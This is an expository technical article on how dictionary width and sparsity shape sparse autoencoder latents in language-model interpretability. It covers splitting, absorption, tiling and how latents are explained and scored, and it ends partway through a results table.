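# How the number and specificity of sparse autoencoder latents affect their interpretation and evaluation

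## Sparse autoencoders and how their latents are read

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may hold thousands or millions of them. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes. They appeal to researchers because many of the learned directions match something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or an error in computer code. Training does not label the directions, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one means, usually by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing a short description of what they share. Such a description can fit all of these texts and still be wrong, because it may also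 fit a great deal of text on which the direction is never active.

### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer computes numbers called activations, which can be written as a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. Some of these vectors come from blocks of artificial neurons inside a layer, with one entry per neuron. Others come from the residual stream, the vector that each layer adds its output to and passes to the next layer.

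Reading such a vector one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. A leading hypothesis is that this results from superposition, in which the model represents more features (properties of the text) than it has neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. If a model has more features than that, their directions must overlap, and the features interfere with one another. This interference is tolerable as long as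 few features are present at once, but the overlap makes each neuron respond a little to many features.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition and still got polysemantic neurons, which they explain with a toy example. Suppose there are four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model's average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Whatever the cause, neurons are probably not the best units to interpret, and one has to look for other directions in the same space.

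### Encoding and decoding

An SAE looks for them by compressing and rebuilding the activations under a constraint. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

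Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $z$ is a code with $n$ entries, where $n$ is normally much larger than $d$. The entries of $z$ are the latents. (Many papers call them features. The two words are worth keeping apart, since a latent is something the SAE learned and may or may not correspond to anything the language model itself represents.)

For a single latent $j$, the encoder takes the dot product of the centred activations with row $j$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds a bias. ReLU sets a negative result to zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, which gives the latent's activation $z_j$. If $z_j$ is positive, the latent fires, and the decoder adds column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, scaled by $z_j$, to the reconstruction.

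Nothing in these two equations makes $z$ sparse. In the ReLU version the pressure comes from the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the sizes of all the latent values. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty is a blunt instrument, because it charges for the size of the values as well as for their number, and so it shrinks every active latent towards zero. Gao and colleagues used a different activation function, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

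$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The decoder stays the same, and the loss reduces to the reconstruction error. The designer sets the number of active latents, $k$, directly. Whether a latent fires then depends on the values of the other latents, so the same intermediate value can make it fire on one token but not on another where $k$ other latents have higher values.

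### Width, L0 and firing frequency

Three quantities describe how large and how sparse an SAE is. Its width is $n$, the total number of latents in the dictionary. Its L0 is the number of latents active on one token, averaged over tokens; in a TopK SAE this is $k$ by design. The firing frequency of a latent, $p_j$, is the share of tokens on which it is active. Adding up the firing frequencies of all latents gives the expected number active on a token, which is L0 again, so the mean firing frequency has to be

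$$\bar{p} = \frac{\text{L0}}{n}.$$

If width grows and L0 stays the same, the average latent must fire less often. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The mean firing frequency was therefore below one token in 3,500 for the smallest SAE and below one in 110,000 for the largest. The second figure somewhat overstates the trend, since about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Excluding them raises the upper bound to roughly one in 39,000, which is still eleven times lower than the bound for the smallest SAE.

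### From examples to an explanation

Nobody can read a million latents by hand. Researchers at OpenAI devised an automated procedure for interpreting neurons in 2023, and according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), it has since become the standard one for SAEs too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that is typical in outline.

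1. Run a corpus through the language model and the SAE, and record where each latent fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of text.
2. Collect examples for each latent. The common choice is the top-activating examples, the snippets on which the latent reaches its highest values. Paulo and colleagues also sampled weaker ones, and showed 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked.
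3. Have a person or a language model (the explainer) write an explanation, a short description of when the latent fires.
4. Give the explanation to a second model (the scorer), along with further texts, and check how well it can tell from the explanation alone where the latent fires.

One latent in their paper activates on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer described it as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal. At their prices, explaining a million latents this way would cost about $200.

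The final step takes several forms. Cunningham and colleagues had the scorer predict how strongly a latent would fire, and used the correlation with the true values as the score. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. Another, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which is unsurprising because it fits nearly every English sentence. Paulo and colleagues prefer to ask the scorer only whether the latent fires. They argue that latents are inactive so often that predicting their activity is mostly a matter of predicting whether they fire at all, so a good explanation should work as a binary classifier.

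### Explanation precision and recall

A yes-or-no prediction can go wrong in two ways. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, made this exact by treating an explanation $E$ as the set of texts that fit it. "Years between 2000 and 2003" stands for the strings "2000" to "2003", along with oddities like "the year before 2002"; in practice a tester has to settle for a finite list. If a neuron with that explanation stays silent on "2001", the explanation has promised too much. If the neuron fires on "pizza", the explanation has left something out. Writing $a(q)$ for the activation on a text $q$ from a test set $Q$, they define

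$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in E,\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in E\}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in E,\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}|}.$$

Explanation precision is how often the latent fires on texts that fit the explanation, and explanation recall is how often the explanation fits texts on which the latent fires.

Gao and colleagues recall a case from the original OpenAI work, a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covered every instance of "stop" nonetheless got a high score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent of this kind fires on 50 texts out of 100,000, and that the explanation is "the word *stop*":

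| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text fits the explanation | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |
| Text does not fit | 2 | 98,998 | 99,000 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

The first explanation has a recall of 48/50, or 96%, and a precision of 48/1,000, or 4.8%. A better explanation, "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*", might fit 55 texts, with the latent firing on 47 of them. Its precision would be much higher, at 85%, and its recall slightly lower, at 94%. Anyone judging by recall alone would choose the worse explanation. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranks the two correctly, with 0.09 for the first and 0.90 for the second.

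An explanation of a unit can be too broad or too narrow. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine testing a unit that fires on pets with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.5, because it also covers the bear, monkey and flamingo. "Dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, because it misses the cat. Only "pet" scores 1 on both measures.

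### Two readings of the same table

So far, we have evaluated the explanation as a predictor of where the latent fires. We can also take the described concept as given and ask how well the latent detects it. The table's cells and the fractions stay the same, but their names change.

The names of these measures change when the latent is treated as a classifier for the described concept. Explanation precision, the probability that the latent fires given that the text fits, becomes the latent's sensitivity to the concept. Explanation recall, the probability that the text fits given that the latent fires, becomes what Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and Templeton and colleagues call the latent's specificity. The words "precision" and "recall" also swap meanings. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats latents as classifiers for concepts such as "starts with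 S", so a latent with low recall in that paper does not fire on many words beginning with S. If the explanation is "starts with S", that latent has low explanation precision.

| Probability | Judging the explanation | Judging the latent | "Stop" example |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Latent fires, given that the text fits | Precision | Sensitivity to the concept; recall in Chanin and colleagues | 4.8% |
| Text fits, given that the latent fires | Recall | Specificity in Templeton and colleagues; precision in Chanin and colleagues | 96% |

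A figure of 4.8% may mean that the explanation describes a good latent too broadly, or that the SAE should have learned a latent for "stop" but learned one that misses many instances of it. The figure alone can't show whether the explanation or the SAE is at fault. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity, partly because it was difficult to get an unbiased sample of text about a concept. They also suspected that many latents represent something more specific than their visualisations revealed, in which case a latent would often not fire on text chosen to match its explanation. Tian and colleagues try to separate the two faults by dropping the written explanation. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to its activating examples.

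### Three senses of "specificity"

The word "specific" causes trouble of its own, because the literature uses it in at least three ways.

In everyday use, a specific latent is one that fires on a small, particular set of texts. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is more specific in this sense than a latent for monuments.

Templeton and colleagues call a latent specific if the concept is reliably present when the latent fires, so a latent can be specific even if its concept is broad. One of theirs responds to transit infrastructure of all kinds, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. They had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked latents, including this one, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations matched the descriptions well and weak ones matched less well, so how specific a latent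 appears depends on the activation threshold for counting it as firing. For example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens in Bricken and colleagues' study and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script latent was active. It made up only 25% of the tokens on which the latent was barely active, but 98% of those with activations above 5.

*Specificity* has yet another meaning in statistics. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines it as the true-negative rate, the proportion of people without a condition who correctly test negative. (Templeton and colleagues' quantity is called positive predictive value in medicine.) The true-negative rate is close to useless for rare latents. In the "stop" table, the explanation correctly predicts no activation for 98,998 of the 99,950 texts on which the latent is inactive, a specificity of 99%, even though nineteen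 out of twenty of its positive predictions are false.

Narrowness and explanation precision are nevertheless connected, through Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision} = \text{recall} \times \frac{P(\text{latent fires})}{P(\text{text fits})}$$

If the explanation is still "the word *stop*" but the latent fires on 5 texts instead of 50, and all 5 contain the word, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 0.5%. A rarer latent needs a narrower explanation to have the same precision.

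Gao and colleagues wrote that overly broad explanations become a more severe problem as autoencoders grow and their latents become sparser and more specific (in the everyday sense). Whether they are right depends on how much explanations narrow as the latents do, and on whether the usual tests would detect explanations that stayed too broad.

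## How latents become narrower as the dictionary grows

The average latent fires on a fraction L0/n of tokens, where L0 is the mean number of latents active per token and n is the number of latents in the dictionary. If L0 is 32, the average latent fires on about one token in 1,000 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, and on about two in a million in a dictionary of 16.8 million. Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens for examples. That sample would contain about 19 firings of the average latent in the larger dictionary, fewer than the 40 snippets they showed their explainer. Evaluations often drop latents this rare.

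L0 can stay roughly constant across widths even when the designer fixes only the sparsity penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results for GPT-2 Small SAEs of different widths, all trained with the same penalty. Between widths of 768 and 49,152, L0 rose only from 35 to 42, so the average latent fired on 4.6% of tokens at the smaller width and 0.09% at the larger.

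The mean can fall because the old latents each fire on less text, or because the SAE adds latents for rarer things while the old ones stay the same, so a falling mean doesn't show whether any particular latent became narrower. A latent that does fire on less text may be tracking a finer distinction that the language model makes, or it may be narrower because the training objective favours few active latents.

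### What the objective rewards

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. They found that the reconstruction error follows a joint scaling law in width and $k$, which can be rearranged as

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha}\,k^{\beta_k}\,n^{\beta_n+\gamma \ln k} + e^{\zeta}\,k^{\eta},$$

where $L$ is the error relative to always predicting the mean activation. With Gao and colleagues' fitted values, the exponent of $n$ is about −0.16 at $k = 32$, so each doubling of the width removes about 11% of the first term. The second term doesn't depend on width at all. Going from 32,768 latents to 16.8 million would reduce the total error from about 0.47 to 0.30, of which 0.20 is the second term.

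The wider SAE gets this improvement without using more latents per token, but it picks them from a larger set, so its choice can carry more information. Picking 32 latents out of 32,768 can convey at most about 362 bits, while picking 32 out of 16.8 million can convey up to about 650. Gao and colleagues therefore don't consider it fair to compare errors at different widths. To use this extra capacity, an SAE needs latents that fire in different and more specific circumstances. Dead latents account for little of the fall in mean firing frequency in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, because only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with 65% in Templeton and colleagues' largest.

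Making latents narrower eventually stops being useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space. Each latent would be as narrow as possible, and the dictionary would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting", since it would amount to a list of the activations. Real SAEs are nowhere near this limit, but because widening the dictionary can improve reconstruction in this way, better reconstruction at the same L0 is weak evidence that the extra latents correspond to anything in the model.

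### Finer latents and new ones

The best-known way for latents to narrow is feature splitting, in which several latents in a larger dictionary each fire on some of the inputs that activate one latent in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues increased the width of their SAE from 512 to over 131,000 and found families of related latents. One latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, became three. Leask and colleagues describe one of these as firing on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on text where the encoded data is itself ASCII (plain characters).

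This detail is real, because the three kinds of text do differ. Chanin and colleagues found a similar split in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. One latent fires on tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens beginning with a capital "L". To count such splits, they trained a classifier for the letter on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and recorded a split whenever one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem, because the resulting latents are easy to find and the finer distinction is useful for some purposes.

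When a latent splits into narrower ones, the dictionary can lose the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for full stops, question marks and commas. The language model may still use the general concept, but no latent represents it any more, and its direction remains only as a component of the three narrower ones. If an explainer describes the comma latent as "punctuation marks", the description will fit every example it sees, but if the three marks were equally common, it would have a recall of 100% and a precision of only 33%.

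A wider dictionary also has room for concepts that the smaller one lacked. Templeton and colleagues reported that the less often a concept occurs, the larger a dictionary generally has to be to contain a latent for it. Their larger SAEs had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why one would expect this relationship. Suppose that every feature is either present or absent, that one latent is enough to reconstruct it, and that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with frequency

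$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

A latent reduces the loss in proportion to how often its feature occurs, so the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most common features. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a value that Michaud and colleagues use in a simulation, each doubling of the width makes the rarest covered feature 2.8 times rarer. In this model, existing latents don't change as the dictionary grows, and the average latent gets narrower only because the added latents are narrow.

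In practice both things happen, and Leask and colleagues tell them apart with a method they call stitching, in which they insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the combined SAE represents the same information twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classify latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

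By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel relative to an SAE half the size. One fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher on tokens where this latent fires than on other tokens, about twice the gap for the larger SAE. So the new latent captured something the smaller SAE missed, rather than just splitting an existing latent more finely. The exact share of novel latents is less reliable, since it depends on a threshold that Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data (0.4 for Gemma). They also did not test dictionaries with millions of latents.

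### General latents with holes in them

Absorption is related to splitting but less benign. A general latent remains in the larger dictionary but stops firing on particular cases because a more specific latent fires there instead. Chanin and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, found a Gemma Scope latent that fires on most tokens starting with S and detects them with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short"; a latent for variants of that word fires instead.

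Chanin and colleagues found that the model still represents the first letter of "short" in the usual way, even though the main latent that seems to represent "starts with S" doesn't fire on the word. They had trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to find the direction that represents "starts with S". The "short" latent's decoder contains a component of that direction about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. This effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent.

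This happens because the sparsity objective favours using one latent for two features that occur together. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each uses two active latents, whose values sum to 2. A single latent pointing along the combined direction reconstructs the same vector with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The L1 penalty favours the merged latent because the total value is lower, and TopK favours it because fewer latents are active. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) proves this for a general pair of latents, assuming equally good reconstruction either way.

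Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption deliberately, using artificial activations generated from four features, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then changed one of the rarer features so that it occurred only with the common one. The common feature's latent stopped firing when the rarer feature was present, so it fired 20% of the time instead of 25%. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

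The latent has narrowed to "starts with S, except for *short*", but this narrowing is an artefact because it does not produce a useful finer concept.

Absorption is worse in wider SAEs, since a larger dictionary has more specific latents that can take over cases from a general one. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Chanin and colleagues also found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser Gemma Scope SAEs. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't fire at all and one other latent clearly dominates. Tian and colleagues found that latents in wider SAEs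 are less sensitive on average, and absorption may be part of the reason.

### Combinations and tilings

Absorption occurs only when one feature implies another, but independent features can also end up in a single latent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination and use only one at a time. If all combinations are equally common, each latent fires on a ninth of the inputs instead of a third. The "blue square" latent is easy to interpret, but if the language model represents colour and shape separately, the latent does not show this.

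To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents (meta-latents) and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

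Many narrow latents are therefore at least partly combinations of broader ones. The Einstein latent may still be more than a combination. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the rest might be specific to Einstein. A representation of him would presumably be useful in a model that has learned facts about him. A latent of this kind may be both a product of the sparsity pressure and a useful unit, unlike the holes left by absorption.

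The feature may also be a feature manifold, which takes a range of values in several dimensions instead of lying along a single direction. Some features seem to have this structure, and days of the week are a known example. Leask and colleagues cite work in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the activations on weekday names as a cycle. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that each latent fires on one arc, with the arcs together covering the circle. Adding latents made the arcs shorter and kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens of latents. If 24 latents fired on arcs of equal length with no overlap, a description of the whole circle would have a precision of about 4% for any one latent.

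Tiling might also use up latents that could otherwise have represented something new. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the loss on a manifold falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where $n_i$ is the number of latents on it. If every feature behaves like this and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$ (the number that sets how fast feature frequencies fall off), the number of features that an SAE of width $N$ discovers grows as

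$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

which is slower than $N$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the width yields only 1.66 times as many features. In one simulation a single very common manifold was enough to do most of the damage, and an SAE with 100 million latents discovered just 3 million features.

Nobody knows whether real SAEs are in this regime, because the true frequencies of features and the shapes of their manifolds are unknown. Michaud and colleagues found that when the points in their toy data varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs did not tile the manifold, and the loss stopped improving early. If real manifolds are like this, tiling may contribute little to the narrowness of latents in large dictionaries.

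### Width and L0 are separate settings

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed L0. Changing L0 also changes how often latents fire, but its effects differ from those of changing width. Gao and colleagues found that adding latents generally improved their quality metrics. Raising L0 made latents harder to explain with simple token patterns but, up to a point, made it easier to find latents that matched known concepts. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments, latents in SAEs with a low L0 seldom fired on words with the wrong first letter but missed many with the right one. At high L0, the pattern reversed. At any given width, an explanation such as "starts with S" would therefore have high recall and low precision at low L0 as a prediction of when the latent fires.

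Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that too low an L0 can make latents mix features together, so lowering it doesn't simply trade accuracy for clarity. They built artificial data from five features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the feature they tended to occur with. When they made the correlations negative, the latents picked up negative components instead.

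The SAE mixes features because doing so lowers its loss. In a larger version with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso forced L0 down to 5. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88. Every latent was affected when L0 was too low. An L0 that was too high also produced mixed latents, but many were correct. A latent can therefore fire on few tokens and still have a decoder direction that combines several features.

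Real models have no list of true features to compare with, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly decoder directions overlap with arbitrary activations, reasoning that a latent for one feature should have little to do with most text. In SAEs of width 32,768 on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this measure and performance on over 100 classification tasks both pointed to an L0 of around 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. At this width, the average latent fires on one token in 164 if L0 is 200 and on one in 1,024 if L0 is 32, so some of the narrowness of latents in existing SAEs may come from a low L0 rather than a large dictionary.

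An L0 of 200 is probably not best in every case. Some latents seemed to improve at an L0 of 750 while others got worse, which suggests that the best firing threshold differs from latent to latent. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer.

### Training against the artefacts

A smaller dictionary would avoid some of these problems at the cost of missing rarer concepts. Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep both levels of detail with Matryoshka SAEs, which they named after the Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors for several prefixes of the dictionary:

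$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix lengths. The loss also has an auxiliary term. Suppose the latent for female words is among the first 2,000 and the one for "Lily" comes much later. If the early latent did not fire on "Lily", the reconstruction from the first 2,000 latents would be worse, and the later latent could not correct it because it is not part of that reconstruction. Training therefore favors an early latent that still fires on "Lily".

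In an artificial hierarchy of features, the Matryoshka SAE recovered general features that stayed active alongside the specific ones, whereas a standard SAE showed absorption. On Gemma-2-2B, it had less absorption than standard SAEs and its decoder directions were less similar to one another, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. Its dictionary contains a latent for a broad concept as well as latents for special cases of that concept. The mean firing frequency is still L0/n, so if some latents remain general and fire often, the rest must fire even less. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs, or runs with different sparsity levels, learn the same latents.

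Jin and colleagues' method, cross-sample consistency regularisation (C²R), leaves the dictionary flat and adds a penalty on pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. For a latent $i$ and its nearest neighbour $j$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or zero if it is negative) and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations over a whole batch of tokens. Suppose a concept occurs on 100 tokens with strength 1. The ordinary L1 penalty is 100 whether one latent handles them all or two latents handle 50 each. The sum of norms is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ with one latent and $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$ with two, so the new penalty favours keeping the concept together.

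Jin and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents. In five runs with an L0 of 100, the absorption score averaged 0.19 for a standard SAE (BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch) and 0.04 for a Matryoshka SAE. C²R also reduced absorption and splitting, without the loss in reconstruction. It beat Matryoshka training on absorption in the five runs but not in their main comparison across sparsity levels, so it is unclear which method is better on this measure.

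However, the penalty doesn't separate needless duplicates from latents that mark a useful distinction. Latents for capital and lower-case L might well have similar directions, and merging them would lose the distinction between the two cases. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

The standard SAE and the Matryoshka SAE both scored 0.931 on the usual test with an explainer and a scorer, even though their absorption differed fivefold. The test used a sample of latents from each SAE.

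## What the strongest examples show and what they leave out

Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer a prompt with a worked example in which three snippets include the marked phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", but "idioms" or "positive sentiment" alone would also fit the snippets. To choose among these explanations, one would need to know whether the latent fires on a gloomy idiom or on a cheerful sentence without an idiom. If the latent is inactive on both, the explainer's input won't show it, because that input includes only text on which the latent fires.

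Examples of text that activate a latent can rule out an explanation that is too narrow, because some of them won't fit it, but they can't rule out one that is too broad. In an English corpus, for instance, the explanation "English text" fits every example. If the explainer is given only the strongest examples, they may not rule out an explanation that is too narrow either, when the text that would contradict it activates the latent only weakly.

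### One latent, both errors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent fires on 200 snippets out of a million. In 50 of them someone is tuning a violin, a cello or a guitar, and the latent has an activation of 8. In the other 150 its activation is 1, and most of these are about adjusting some other device, such as focusing a telescope or calibrating a scale. The top 40 examples are all about tuning, and each of these explanations fits all 40:

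| Explanation | Texts that fit | Latent fires on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| String instruments | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 25% |
| Tuning a string instrument | 52 | 50 | 96% | 25% |
| Adjusting a device until it works properly | 220 | 190 | 86% | 95% |

The explanation "string instruments" is too broad, because the latent is inactive on 95% of the texts about them, and too narrow, because it leaves out the telescopes and scales. "Tuning a string instrument" removes nearly all the false positives but still misses three-quarters of the firings. "Adjusting a device until it works properly" is by far the best explanation, but few people would write it after reading 40 snippets about violins, cellos and guitars.

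If the 40 examples were a random sample of the latent's firings, the fact that they are all about tuning would be good evidence against the label "string instruments". Only 5% of texts about string instruments mention tuning, so a latent that fired on any such text would be very unlikely to produce 40 examples about it. Top-activating examples don't support the same inference, because a latent for string instruments might simply fire most strongly on tuning. Choosing the strongest examples therefore hides the weaker firings and also removes evidence about which texts the latent doesn't fire on.

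Templeton and colleagues describe a latent that is easy to explain too broadly or too narrowly. It fired on a Python function with a variable misspelt as "rihgt". It did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose, so "typos" would be too broad an explanation. It also fired on a division by zero and on invalid input to a function, so "typos in code" would be too narrow. They learned this by writing test cases, because the original example alone would not have shown either fact.

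### The corpus behind the examples

Which examples rank highest also depends on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and found that a neuron can seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex.

The illusion arises partly because common corpora cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences, so the strongest examples from one corpus may show only some of what a neuron encodes. The geometry of BERT's embedding space also contributes. If sentences with similar meanings lie close together, those farthest in some direction will often be neighbours, so they will have something in common even if the direction means nothing in particular. The illusion arose for linear combinations of neurons as well. An SAE's encoder computes such combinations, so its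 latents could in principle show the same illusion.

The apparent explanation in BERT was too narrow. Gao and colleagues later borrowed the word "illusion" for explanations that are too broad.

Whether an SAE latent has any examples at all can depend on the corpus searched. Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens of the RedPajama-v2 corpus using an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B. On average across layers, 15% of the latents never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never fired and 15% fired no more than 200 times. An SAE with 16,000 latents was less sensitive to the corpus, and only about 10% of its latents fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2.

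The latents that did fire were about equally easy to explain in both corpora, with median scores of 0.74 and 0.76 on one test. This is reassuring about the overall quality of the explanations, but a given latent could still get a different explanation from each corpus.

### Showing the explainer weaker examples

An obvious remedy is to show the explainer weaker examples too. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the snippets it sees: the top-activating ones, a random sample of all those that activate the latent, and equal numbers from each decile of the latent's activations. For more than 500 latents, they tested each explanation on 100 snippets that activate the latent, 10 from each decile, and 100 that don't.

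In one test, detection, the scorer judges whether the latent fires anywhere in a snippet. In another, fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones. For the embedding score, a small model measures how closely each snippet resembles the explanation. The median scores were:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top-activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
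| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

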